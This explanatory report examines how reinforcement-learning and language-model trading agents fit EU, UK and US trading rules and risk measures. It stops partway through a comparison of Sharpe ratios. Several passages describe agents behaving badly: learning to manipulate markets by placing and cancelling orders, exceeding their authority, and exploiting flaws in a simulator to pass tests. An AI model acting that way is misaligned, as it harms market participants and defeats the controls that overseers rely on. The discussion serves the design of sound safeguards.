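# Do reinforcement-learning trading agents meet regulatory and fiduciary risk expectations?

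## What is a learned trading policy, and where is one used?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system takes an action and receives a number that scores the outcome, and over many attempts training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In financial markets, RL produces programs that decide what to buy or sell, when, and in what quantity. Algorithmic trading is decades old, but people wrote most of the rules in the older programs. With RL, people choose the score and the available actions, and training produces the rule that turns what the system observes into an action. Researchers call this rule a policy and the system that carries it out an agent.

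Market supervisors require trading firms to have checks that stop faulty orders. Bank regulators expect banks to hold capital against possible losses and to show that their models work. People who manage money for clients often owe them a fiduciary duty, which means they must act with care and loyalty. How well a learned policy meets these demands depends a good deal on what the firm uses it for.

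### One order, fifty decisions

Suppose an agent must sell 100,000 shares of a company before the market closes, and the shares opened at $50. Selling them all at once would use up the buyers offering good prices and drive the price down, an effect traders call market impact. Selling a little at a time avoids most of that, but leaves the agent holding the remaining shares for hours while their price moves for other reasons.

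An agent selling a block of shares over a day might make fifty decisions. Before each one, it observes how many shares and how much time remain, the best prices on offer, the quantities waiting in the order book (the exchange's list of unfilled orders), and how much the price has fluctuated recently. It then chooses from a set of actions defined by its designers, which might include selling nothing, selling 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 shares immediately, or posting an offer at a slightly better price and waiting for a buyer. If the opening price was $50 and the agent sells 2,000 shares at $49.97, it receives $60 less than those shares were worth at the open, so its reward is −60, less any fees. The sum of the day's rewards, with the sign reversed, is the cost that traders call implementation shortfall.

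Under this design, an agent that never sells anything scores exactly zero, which is better than it would score by selling on an ordinary day. The designers therefore have to add a rule for the close, such as a forced sale of anything left at whatever price is available.

The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable numerical weights, and at the start of training it picks actions more or less at random. The trainers run it through thousands of simulated days. In one common family of methods, the training procedure compares the total reward that followed an action with the total the policy usually obtains from a similar position. It then changes the weights slightly, making the action more probable in such positions if it did better than usual and less probable if it did worse. The total runs to the end of the day, so a sale at a poor price at eleven o'clock can still count as a good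 decision if it left fewer shares to sell as the price fell that afternoon.

Records of past trading cannot show how buyers would have responded to the agent's own sales, so whoever builds the simulator has to make an assumption about market impact. In a practitioners' chapter summarised by CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, Igor Halperin, Petter Kolm and Gordon Ritter recommend training the agent on historical data, then testing it in a simulator that includes impact and delays, and only then going live. For live trading, they recommend limits and a kill switch, which cancels all the agent's orders and stops it at once.

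Their formula for the reward also has a term that the example has so far left out:

reward = profit − costs − λ × risk

The number λ sets how much the designers dislike risk, and it can determine whether the agent learns to sell quickly or slowly. In an invented but plausible example, selling all 100,000 shares in the first hour costs $12,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000. Spreading the sales over the day costs $4,000 on average, but the standard deviation rises to $60,000 because the price has longer to move. If the total penalty is the average cost plus λ times the standard deviation, the slow sale has the lower penalty at λ = 0.1 ($10,000 against $14,000), but the fast sale does at λ = 0.3 ($18,000 against $22,000). The two penalties are equal at λ = 0.2. The client's risk tolerance is therefore a number that an engineer sets before training, and it may be hard to recover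 from the agent's behaviour afterwards.

### A schedule, a forecast and a policy

Traditionally, a trader would handle the same order with a schedule. The simplest schedule sells 2,000 shares at each of the fifty moments, whatever happens; a volume-weighted one sells more at the times of day when the market is usually busy. Anyone can read such a schedule in the morning and say roughly how many shares will remain at noon, which is not possible with a learned policy. The Dutch markets supervisor, the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), writes in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that self-learning models can change the pace and aggressiveness of selling as liquidity and volatility change, and may get better average prices as a result.

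Trading systems can also use machine learning without a learned policy, and this is much more common. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* illustrates the difference with a few lines of code. In one program, a model predicts whether the price will be higher in one second, and a line written by a programmer sends a buy order if so. The prediction may depend on a thousand inputs that nobody can interpret, but the programmer knows exactly what the program will do with it. In the other program, the code reads the state of the market and takes whichever action the trained policy ranks highest. The programmer supplied the list of actions but does not know in advance which one the program will take.

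This difference affects control because even a badly wrong forecast can only trigger a response that somebody wrote, whereas a learned policy can find sequences of permitted actions that nobody anticipated, including good ones.

### Four jobs, four meanings of risk

The example above is an execution task. Someone else has decided to sell, and the agent decides only how. The risk is that the sale brings in less than the opening price implied, either because the agent's own selling lowers the price or because the price falls while the agent waits. This exposure shrinks with each sale and ends by the evening.

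Hedging is harder to score. A bank that has sold a call option (the right to buy a share at a fixed price) loses money if the share rises, so it holds some of the shares as an offset. The textbook method, delta hedging, adjusts that holding continuously to match the option's sensitivity to the share price. In practice, dealers adjust at intervals and pay for every trade, and an agent can learn when an adjustment is worth its cost. The risk is hedging error, the gap between the bank's loss on the option and its gain on the shares. The average gap can be tolerable even when a few days are ruinous, so designers may penalise expected shortfall (ES), which machine-learning papers call CVaR. It is the average loss in a chosen percentage of cases, such as the worst 5%.

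A market maker quotes a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and earns the difference. The agent sets both quotes. If sellers keep coming, it accumulates stock that may fall in value, and some of those sellers know something it does not, which traders call adverse selection. Both risks can build up in minutes.

In portfolio allocation, the agent decides how much of a client's money to hold in each asset and when to change the mix, over weeks or years. Designers usually judge the result by the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns). They also look at ES and maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak in value to a later low. For a retired client, maximum drawdown may be the only one of these measures that matters.

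An agent's low hedging error doesn't show that its drawdowns will be small, so a firm's description of a policy as "risk-aware" is not very informative unless the firm names the risk measure. Even with a risk penalty in its reward, an agent will take large risks when the expected profit outweighs the penalty. For example, a market-making agent penalized for holding inventory will still build a huge inventory if it expects enough profit. CFA Institute therefore lists hard limits on exposure, turnover and share of market volume as an addition to the risk term, both in training and in live use.

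### Language-model agents

Much of the talk about "AI traders" in 2026 concerns a different kind of system, the language-model agent, whose policy is a large language model. It can read news and company reports, keep notes, reason in words, call software tools and then place an order. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) gathered 185 studies from searches that ran to the end of September 2026, and counted 80 in which the system both produced tradable actions and was evaluated on their results.

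Companies that build large language models also train them partly by RL, but the reward typically scores things like helpful answers or correct solutions, not the proceeds of a share sale. Some researchers then train the model on market outcomes. Xia and colleagues treat this as one way to adapt agents, alongside examples in the prompt, further training on labelled data and coordination among several agents. The narrow selling agent has five or six possible actions and a reward that a supervisor could read on one line, whereas a language-model agent may have a goal written as a paragraph of English and a far wider range of actions. It also produces reasons in words, but even a fluent reason may not match what caused the trade.

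Research on learned trading policies is uneven. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of the 80 studies reported explicit transaction costs. Keeping those costs down is most of the problem in executing the order of 100,000 shares.

### What firms actually run

There is little public evidence on narrow RL policies in live markets, partly because trading firms have good reason to keep quiet about what works. The most careful look inside these firms comes from AFM, which in 2022 questioned a sample of Dutch firms that trade at high frequency with their own money. AFM reported that between 80% and 100% of these firms' algorithms for equities and futures contained a machine-learning component, and that almost all of it was price forecasting of the kind described above. AFM found no RL in use, though most of the firms thought RL might become promising. Slides by Bagattini (2024), an economist at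 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, still described RL as rare in practice. Banks had at least experimented with RL. An older Risk.net article, *Machine learning could solve optimal execution problem*, reports that JP Morgan was testing it to optimise its trading schedule.

Later surveys are broader and less informative on this point. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) draws on 728 responses from the third quarter of 2025. Firms reported 836 uses of AI, nearly half of them still in development or experimental. Ten concerned algorithmic trading, three high-frequency trading and 19 portfolio optimisation. Firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous. The thirteen trading uses are a poor measure of the market because Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the responses, a third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer,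 and the Netherlands, home of the firms that AFM had studied, supplied only eight responses. ESMA also defines AI agents as language models with access to tools, so its figure for "agentic" systems (17% of uses) excludes narrow RL policies.

The French regulator, the Autorité des Marchés Financiers (AMF), found much the same pattern in a smaller sample. For *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), 69 financial firms described 106 uses of AI, and only 1% of these uses applied directly to providing investment services. The report goes on to describe generative AI, language processing, supervised learning, agentic systems and deep learning, but not RL.

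AFM's tone has changed noticeably since 2022. By April 2026 it was describing self-learning models at brokers and market makers as a current development, though it judged that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread" and typically remained subject to human-designed approvals. AFM gave no count, and "self-learning" covers more than RL.

### The practitioners' account

The most detailed description of current practice comes from the industry. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private, market-led body whose members are participants in wholesale markets, and FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), published in February, rests on discussions with those members. It sorts the uses of AI around trading into three categories:

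- Support tools, such as programs that draft research or turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket. These mostly do not touch the market.
- Input modules, which supply forecasts of price, volume or liquidity to a larger system whose other parts contain no AI. FMSB's members cited this use most often.
- System logic, where AI helps to decide what the system does: which venue to use, how to split a large order, how to manage the risk of a position.

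The agent selling 100,000 shares falls under system logic. FMSB places RL among "moderate to advanced" techniques, but argues that risk comes more from the scope and complexity of the task than from the technique. For example, a simple model that controls a whole trading book could do more harm than a sophisticated one that picks between two exchanges.

According to FMSB, no market-facing AI model in current trading environments is fully autonomous. Each is part of a larger trading system, with human supervision and controls that do not themselves rely on AI. Every order must pass these controls, which include price collars, order size limits, and position or loss limits, before it reaches the market. FMSB's central claim is that these controls cap the exposure a model can create, regardless of how the model works internally. FMSB concludes that firms should put more effort into monitoring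 a model's outputs than into explaining its internal workings, and that, given existing rules on model risk and algorithmic trading, there is no clear need for a separate AI regime.

Two of the review's illustrative case studies involve RL. In one, a currency dealer uses it to optimise execution and to adjust the prices it shows to clients. The policy's recommendations pass through independent limits on position, size and price, and FMSB regards the risk as well managed. In the other, two dealers use RL agents to make markets in corporate bonds with limited human input. FMSB is much less comfortable with this case. Both agents might withdraw their quotes at the same moment, or one might mistake the effect of its own trades for a signal and trade faster. An agent might also learn to improve its results by placing and cancelling large orders, a form of market manipulation. FMSB asks for separate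 controls that detect forbidden patterns, a named owner of the code and a named business owner for each agent. It concedes that this much autonomy would make it hard to say how a firm should test the system.

The concession limits the central claim. The capping argument holds for the size of a loss, provided that somebody has set the right limits, but it is weaker for conduct. A gateway that blocks any order above 5,000 shares will stop an agent from dumping 100,000 at once, but not from placing twenty orders of 5,000 in a minute unless another limit covers speed or total volume. It also does nothing to stop a small deceptive order. FMSB's members have an interest in the conclusion that existing rules suffice, and the review offers no figures that an outsider could check. However, the review's answer on whether fully autonomous systems trade today agrees with AFM's.

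Press reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest the same. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advised readers to take banks' claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", since the term has no clear definition and the returns are hard to measure. In November, traders described in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said their jobs were safe for a while, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they have an interest in believing this. Four days later, *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) featured Alex Voitenok, a deputy chief investment officer at the asset manager Acadian, on how AI-driven execution works with human oversight. Supervised automated execution is very different from an agent that chooses its own investments, so a firm can consistently adopt it while distrusting such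 agents.

### Which duties fall on whom

Financial rules apply mainly to the firm and its activity, so two firms using the same trained network can have different obligations. In the EU, much depends on whether a system meets the definition of algorithmic trading in MiFID II, the main directive on investment services. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that the definition covers a program that determines any aspect of an order beyond routing it to a venue or processing it after the trade. The selling agent meets this definition because it chooses timing and size. Manta and Marinai's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* notes that ESMA's guidance on these rules concerns banks as well as investment firms. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) addressed its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*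 to principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The review restates existing requirements without adding new ones.

| Firm | Likely job for a learned policy | Main duties that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Hedging, market making | EU: MiFID II rules if it trades by algorithm. US: supervisors' guidance on model risk. UK: model-risk principles for banks that use approved internal models for capital. Capital rules for trading losses in all three |
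| Principal trading firm | Market making, short-term trading | EU: MiFID II rules on algorithmic trading. UK: the FCA's equivalent rules. Usually no fiduciary duty, since it has no clients |
| Broker | Execution of clients' orders | US: the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, for broker-dealers with access to a trading venue, and a duty to seek best execution. EU: MiFID II rules |
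| Investment adviser | Portfolio allocation for clients | US: fiduciary duty of care and loyalty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 |
| Fund | Portfolio allocation, use of derivatives | US registered funds: the Investment Company Act of 1940, with a limit based on value at risk (a loss threshold at a stated probability) for funds that use derivatives heavily |

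## What must a firm do before and while an algorithm trades?

Suppose a broker in Paris wants to use the selling agent on its clients' orders. The network's weights were fixed when training ended and will not change while it trades. Most of the broker's obligations come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, one of the regulatory technical standards that fill in the details of MiFID II. It has applied since January 2018 to investment firms in the EU that trade by algorithm. The FCA's glossary entry *MiFID RTS 6* confirms that Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, so a London firm has much the same obligations.

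RTS 6 has no provisions on AI, and it applies whether a person wrote the trading rule or training produced it. ESMA explained how it reads RTS 6 in a supervisory briefing of 26 February 2026, which does discuss AI. ESMA (2026) calls the briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool", and it is outside the "comply or explain" procedure, under which national supervisors must tell ESMA if they don't intend to follow a guideline. But ESMA encourages supervisors to use the briefing in inspections and when authorising firms, so a broker would be unwise to ignore it.

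### Before the first order

The broker must first know which algorithms it is running. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to trace every order to the algorithm that sent it and to the trader, desk or client behind it. In practice this requires an inventory, which the FCA expects firms to keep. The best inventories it saw listed each algorithm's intended behaviour, owner, approved operators and the markets it traded on, and some also listed its risk limits.

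The broker must then test the agent. Under RTS 6, the testing methods must ensure that the agent "does not behave in an unintended manner", complies with the exchange's rules and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. The agent must also keep working in stressed markets, and the broker must be able to switch it off. A narrower test, called conformance testing, checks whether the agent's messages interact with the exchange's order matching as intended and whether the agent handles incoming data properly.

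Most of these tests have to run in an environment separate from live trading. Anyone who trains a policy by RL already has a simulator, so this requirement is easy to meet. However, RTS 6 does not prohibit the broker from testing in the same simulator it used for training, and that would be a weak test. If the simulator wrongly assumes that new buyers arrive two seconds after every sale, the policy will have learned to sell every two seconds and will score well on the test by doing so.

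A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. For each later material change to the software, the broker must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

The broker first deploys an approved algorithm on a small scale, with limits set beforehand on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. For example, the agent might begin with five heavily traded shares on one exchange and orders of at most 500 shares. Some firms in the FCA's review sent small pilot trades and examined them closely. A learned policy can go through this stage as easily as any other program and probably benefits more, because live trading gives the first real evidence of how buyers respond to the agent's own sales.

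RTS 6's testing requirements do not apply to algorithms that only make investment decisions, provided people execute the resulting orders by non-automated means. A portfolio-allocation agent whose output goes to a human dealer might qualify for this exemption, but the selling agent would not.

### While it trades

Every order must pass automatic checks before it reaches the exchange. RTS 6 specifies the checks, but the firm sets the numerical limits. The settings below are invented.

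| Pre-trade control | What it stops | Possible setting for the selling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside set price bounds, both singly and over a period | A sale more than 1% below the last price, or 3% below the price ten minutes ago |
| Maximum order value | Orders of uncommonly large value | $300,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Orders of uncommonly large size | 5,000 shares |
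| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | 100 messages a minute |
| Execution throttle | Further repeats of a strategy until a designated employee re-enables it | Ten sales in five minutes |

If an agent split a client's order to sell 100,000 shares into twenty orders of 5,000 and sent them within a minute, each would pass the volume limit. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well as to the pieces, and to check the running total so that a looping algorithm cannot sell more than the client asked. That check would block a twenty-first order but allow the first twenty, which total exactly 100,000 shares. The throttle would stop the agent halfway through them.

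The broker needs a throttle more than any other control, but it might be able to argue that it can omit one. ESMA accepts that a control may not be pertinent, and gives the example of a throttle on a strategy that has no pre-set repeated execution. A learned policy arguably fits that description because it makes a new decision at each step. The firm would then have to justify the omission in its yearly self-assessment.

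ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A hard block stops the order, and a trader cannot lift it alone; changing its settings should involve the risk and compliance functions. A soft block gives a warning at a lower threshold, and a trader may override it, preferably through a deliberate step such as entering the order again. Overriding a soft block this way requires a trader to be present. If an agent makes fifty decisions a day by itself, the broker has to choose whether a soft block pauses the agent until somebody checks or only sends an alert. ESMA would also like firms to write hard blocks into the algorithm's code where possible. Firms cannot write a hard block into a network's weights, so they have to put it in ordinary code around the policy.

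RTS 6 allows the broker to send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it.

The trader in charge of the agent and a risk function that does not answer to that trader both monitor it during trading hours. Their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and the alerts should help staff to spot "unanticipated" activity. Any departure from a fixed schedule of 2,000 shares per step is unanticipated, but the selling agent varies how much it sells, so someone has to establish its normal range. If between 35,000 and 65,000 shares remained unsold at noon on 99% of simulated days, a figure outside that range is a reasonable trigger for an alert, though an imperfect one, because the agent may have good reason to sell faster in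 a falling market.

The kill switch is simpler by comparison. The broker must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, however the agent chose them. But cancelling orders does not sell the remaining shares. If the broker stops the agent at two o'clock with 40,000 shares left, a person or another system has to sell them. RTS 6 requires the firm to have arrangements for outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disorderly trading. A plain schedule is an obvious substitute for the selling agent. A bank that switches off a hedging agent during a crash has a harder problem, because its options keep changing in value.

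A separate automated system checks all the firm's orders and trades for signs of market manipulation. It must be able to replay past activity and must produce its alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day where people do part of the work. The firm also tracks its actual exposure continuously. High-frequency traders must keep records of every order for five years.

### The yearly examination

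Once a year the firm assesses itself against RTS 6. Its risk function writes a validation report on the algorithms, their governance and the emergency arrangements. Internal audit reviews the report if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies it identifies. ESMA wants the assessment to give an explicit conclusion on each article of RTS 6.

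The examination includes a load test. The firm doubles the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months and checks that its systems can cope with that many. It does the same with its highest trading volume. For a neural network, this tests whether there is enough computing capacity for the policy to keep producing answers in time. The test can show that the agent will keep running in a market panic, but not that it will act sensibly. Firms must also test how their systems, controls and procedures withstand market stress, but RTS 6 leaves the design of those tests to them.

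### What ESMA counts as a change

RTS 6 relies on the words "algorithm", "strategy" and "material change" without defining them. ESMA's briefing supplies definitions.

An algorithm is a computerised set of instructions or rules that decides at least one parameter of an order by itself, such as its timing, price or quantity. A trained network clearly meets this definition. Human approval does not exempt a system from the rules, so a firm is still trading by algorithm if a language-model agent drafts an order and a trader approves it. A program that only points out an opportunity is outside the definition, as long as no algorithm executes the trade.

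ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that runs through one or more algorithms and autonomously pursues a defined objective, such as market making or low-cost execution. It defines the term because firms can lump many markets together as one strategy or claim to have thousands, and a supervisor who sees disorderly trading needs to find the strategy responsible. Algorithms must therefore be testable and controllable, and each strategy must be testable, distinguishable from others and visible in the firm's trading behaviour.

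The selling agent fits ESMA's definition of a single strategy because it has one job. A market-making agent for 300 bonds is less clear. Suppose it has learned to stop quoting on some days and bet on the direction of prices instead. It could count as one strategy because it has one objective, or as two because it trades in two different ways. ESMA's definition doesn't settle this, but a firm that lists one strategy and tests only the quoting leaves the riskier directional bets untested.

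ESMA's definition of a material change is broad. It covers anything that could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, the risks it carries or its compliance with the rules. Firms must approve, timestamp and record all such changes, and test after each one. ESMA then lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting:

- decision rules, such as how the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity
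- execution behaviour, such as order types or the way it splits orders
- scope, such as new instruments, venues or asset classes
- risk controls, including thresholds, alerts and the logic of the kill switch
- outside dependencies, such as data feeds, suppliers or access arrangements
- adaptive capabilities, meaning retraining or modifying a machine-learning component

These passages are hard to reconcile. If retraining is a material change, the firm must run a new test, but if it only appears on a list of good practice, the firm need only consider one. The definition seems the better guide, because retraining changes the network's weights, which may alter its behaviour even if the programmers change nothing else. The cautious course for the Paris broker is to treat each retrained network as a new version that needs testing and approval.

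ESMA also warns, twice, that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the broker retrains the agent every month and treats a change as material only if the share of an order sold in the first hour differs from the previous month's by more than five percentage points. The original version sells 20% in the first hour, and each retraining adds three points. After six months the agent sells 38%, but no retraining has triggered a review. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one would catch the drift at the second retraining. Bank supervisors have their own guidance on such drift.

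### What ESMA expects on AI

ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but it identifies two relevant requirements in RTS 6. The first is the yearly self-assessment, where supervisors should look at how the firm has taken its use of AI into account. The second requires compliance staff to know, at least in general terms, how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

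Requiring a firm to explain individual trades demands more than requiring its compliance staff to understand the algorithm. With good documentation, a compliance officer can understand the selling agent's objective, inputs, possible actions, limits and usual behaviour, even if no one can explain why it sold 2,000 shares at 11:04 rather than 11:05. Most firms could not give that explanation for a neural network, and requiring it would conflict with FMSB's advice to spend more effort on monitoring outputs than on explaining internal workings. ESMA's text can be read either way, but the wording of RTS 6, which is binding, supports requiring only the general understanding.

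RL appears once in the briefing, in the guidance on setting pre-trade controls. ESMA lists it among technologies that generate trading signals for "traditional" algorithmic technology to act on, and tells firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set their limits. This describes a forecast feeding a conventional program and does not really cover an agent that picks the order itself, although the advice on limits makes at least as much sense for such an agent.

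### Is a trading algorithm "high-risk" under the AI Act?

As the law stands in December 2026, the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not class trading agents as high-risk, the category that carries most of the Act's obligations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into that category, neither of which covers trading. A system can qualify because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under listed EU product laws, or because its use appears in the Act's Annex III.

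The closest entry in Annex III is point 5, on access to essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* says it lists four uses, including deciding on public benefits and scoring individuals' creditworthiness. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, report that the draft guidelines give stock trading as an example of a financial service that is not "essential". This gives only limited support for excluding trading algorithms, because the example concerns credit checks on people who want a service, not algorithms that place orders. ESMA says directly that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk uses, though the list comes up for review every year. Linklaters' *MiFID II* reads ESMA the same way.

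The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, with the changes taking effect on 27 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they postpone the high-risk obligations, ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and simplify paperwork for smaller companies. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses in Annex III. The amendments do not add trading to the high-risk class.

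The Act classes a trading firm's program for scoring job applicants as high-risk, but not the program that trades its capital. A learned trading policy would almost certainly still meet the Act's definition of an AI system, and ESMA expects firms to build any requirements that apply into their RTS 6 governance. Few would apply to the selling agent, because it deals only with an exchange. A language-model agent that takes instructions from retail clients would trigger the Act's transparency rules for systems that interact directly with people.

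### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's August 2025 review of ten principal trading firms of different sizes is the best recent evidence on how firms handle RTS 6. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms about particular areas.

The results were fairly good, and self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and many placed them on an internal server so that a bad order could not leave the firm's systems. Most had a complete inventory and a clear definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. The firms that tested better ran their algorithms against periods of market stress and added new periods as they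 occurred.

Other firms had out-of-date policies, no written definition of a material change, or controls with no clear owner. Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6. Some simulator tests were unsophisticated or covered too few market scenarios. In some firms, compliance staff did not know enough about the algorithms to challenge the people who ran them, and some also had a weak grasp of the pre-trade controls. The FCA also found that some firms mainly tested whether the algorithm worked and relied mostly on post-trade surveillance to check conduct.

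The FCA does not seem to have been alarmed. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, says that the FCA had asked for attestations (formal assurances from a firm) in two cases and had sent no further data requests since the review. The FCA may be stricter about AI more generally. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned of action over problems the FCA had detected at more than 200 financial companies.

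The review's findings matter for machine learning, although it does not discuss the subject. The firms were strongest on blocking bad orders at the gateway, where an algorithm's inner workings make no difference. They were weaker on testing for misconduct and on the technical knowledge of their compliance staff, and a firm that uses a learned policy needs more of both.

### The American rules

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010. It applies to broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or that give customers access through their connection. The broker must set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for itself, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. The systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate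 earlier orders.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a hedge fund cannot send its agent's orders through a broker's connection with only the fund's own checks in place. A narrow exception covers some regulatory checks when the customer is itself a registered broker-dealer. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Similarly, under RTS 6, only the European firm providing market access may set the limits on a client's orders. The SEC first enforced Rule 15c3-5 against Knight Capital, whose faulty software had flooded the market with orders in 2012.

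Rule 15c3-5 does not require anyone to test the algorithm behind the gateway, so a learned policy raises no special difficulty under it. But the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US broker-dealers, recommended in Regulatory Notice 15-09 (2015) that firms test algorithms before release, record code changes, monitor new algorithms closely and have a quick way to disable them. These are suggestions, but FINRA's general duty of supervision is binding. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying an equity trading algorithm to register as securities traders. For a learned policy, that presumably includes whoever writes the reward, even though training replaces much of a programmer's work.

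FINRA has said since 2024 that its existing rules are technologically neutral and apply to AI as they would to any other tool. In its December 2025 oversight report, it said the risks of AI agents include badly designed reward functions, agents that exceed their authority, and chains of reasoning that are hard to audit. These risks are closer to the problems of RL than anything in RTS 6.

US futures have a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It proposed detailed rules for automated traders in 2015, then dropped them in 2020 in favour of principles that bind the exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and reduce disruption from electronic trading, and must put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls. Clearing brokers must also screen orders against risk limits. In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory on AI that added no new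 obligations but reminded regulated firms that existing ones still apply. When a trading firm's agent sends orders to a US futures exchange, the exchange or the firm's clearing broker therefore applies most of these limits, and the firm has no direct equivalent of the testing duties in RTS 6.

### What a fixed policy strains

A firm can meet some requirements as easily for the selling agent as for any other program. These are the ones that apply to orders, such as price collars, message limits, the kill switch and record-keeping. Requirements that concern what the firm knows in advance are harder to meet, especially the requirement that an algorithm not behave in an unintended manner.

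When an algorithm follows a written schedule, its code fairly states what its designers intended. A reviewer can read the code and confirm that it never sells more than 2,000 shares at once. The selling agent's designers specified only the reward, the list of actions and the limits, and its behaviour came from training. An objective such as "Sell 100,000 shares at low trading cost by the close" leaves open many ways of selling. The broker therefore has to write down which behaviour it does not want, such as posting offers intended to be cancelled, and test for it.

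An agent can pass every simulated test and still misbehave in live trading. Suppose it completes 1,000 independent simulated days without the unwanted behaviour. If the true chance per day is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The broker can therefore be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 0.3%. If it uses the agent on 40 orders a day for 250 days, that is 10,000 runs a year, and the test result is compatible with about 30 bad runs. To reduce that figure to one a year, the broker would need about 30,000 simulated days without the behaviour.

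Simulating a trading day takes little compute, so this testing is feasible. But the calculation holds only if the simulator resembles the market, and the days that matter most are stressed ones, which are rare in the historical data. The same calculation applies to testing any complicated program from the outside, but for most conventional algorithms the firm can also read the rules the program follows.

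The broker can make up for some of this by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent can only sell immediately, it cannot mislead anyone by posting offers and then cancelling them. This restriction gives more certainty than any amount of testing, but the client will probably get a slightly worse price.

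## How do researchers' risk measures differ from regulators'?

Price collars and order limits apply to single orders or to a few minutes of trading, so they do not show how much a policy could lose over a day, a month or a year. Researchers who train trading agents mostly describe that risk with the Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown, while the rules for banks and funds use value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). The researchers' measures can rank two policies in the opposite order from the regulators' measures.

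### Four measures

For daily returns R and a daily risk-free rate r, the formula for the Sharpe ratio is:

annual Sharpe ratio = √252 × average(R − r) ÷ standard deviation(R − r)

A year has about 252 trading days, and multiplying by √252 assumes that each day's return is independent of the last. The standard deviation counts unusually large gains and unusually large losses equally as risk.

Maximum drawdown takes two steps. If V is the value of the portfolio:

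drawdown on day t = (highest V so far − V on day t) ÷ highest V so far

maximum drawdown = the largest drawdown on any day

Maximum drawdown, unlike the other three measures, depends on the order of the returns. Two gains of 10% followed by two losses of 10% give a maximum drawdown of 19%. If the gains and losses alternate, starting with a gain, it is only 10.9%, although the portfolio ends at the same value. Maximum drawdown also never falls as a record gets longer, so a figure from two years of trading is not comparable with one from ten.

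VaR is a loss threshold. If L is the loss over a chosen period, counting a gain as a negative loss:

VaR at level α = the smallest number x for which the probability that L ≤ x is at least α

A one-day 99% VaR of $1 million means the portfolio should lose more than $1 million on at most one day in a hundred. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses could be on those days.

ES is the average over the tail that VaR cuts off:

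ES at level α = the average of VaR at level u, for all u between α and 1

Expected shortfall (ES) at the 97.5% level is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 99% value at risk (VaR) is 2.33σ − μ and the 97.5% ES is 2.34σ − μ, so a regulator can replace one with the other and hardly change the figure. The two measures diverge when large losses are more common than a normal distribution implies.

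### Two policies with the same Sharpe ratio

Policy A has normally distributed daily returns with a mean of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%. Policy B gains 0.15% on 99% of days and loses 9.90% on the other 1%. B's returns resemble those of a seller of crash insurance, who collects a small premium almost every day and occasionally makes a very large payment.

B's mean is 0.99 × 0.15% − 0.01 × 9.90%, or 0.0495%, and its standard deviation is also almost exactly 1%. The table below assumes a risk-free rate of zero and independent daily returns. It includes the Sortino ratio, which is similar to the Sharpe ratio but divides by the downside deviation, a kind of standard deviation calculated from losses alone.

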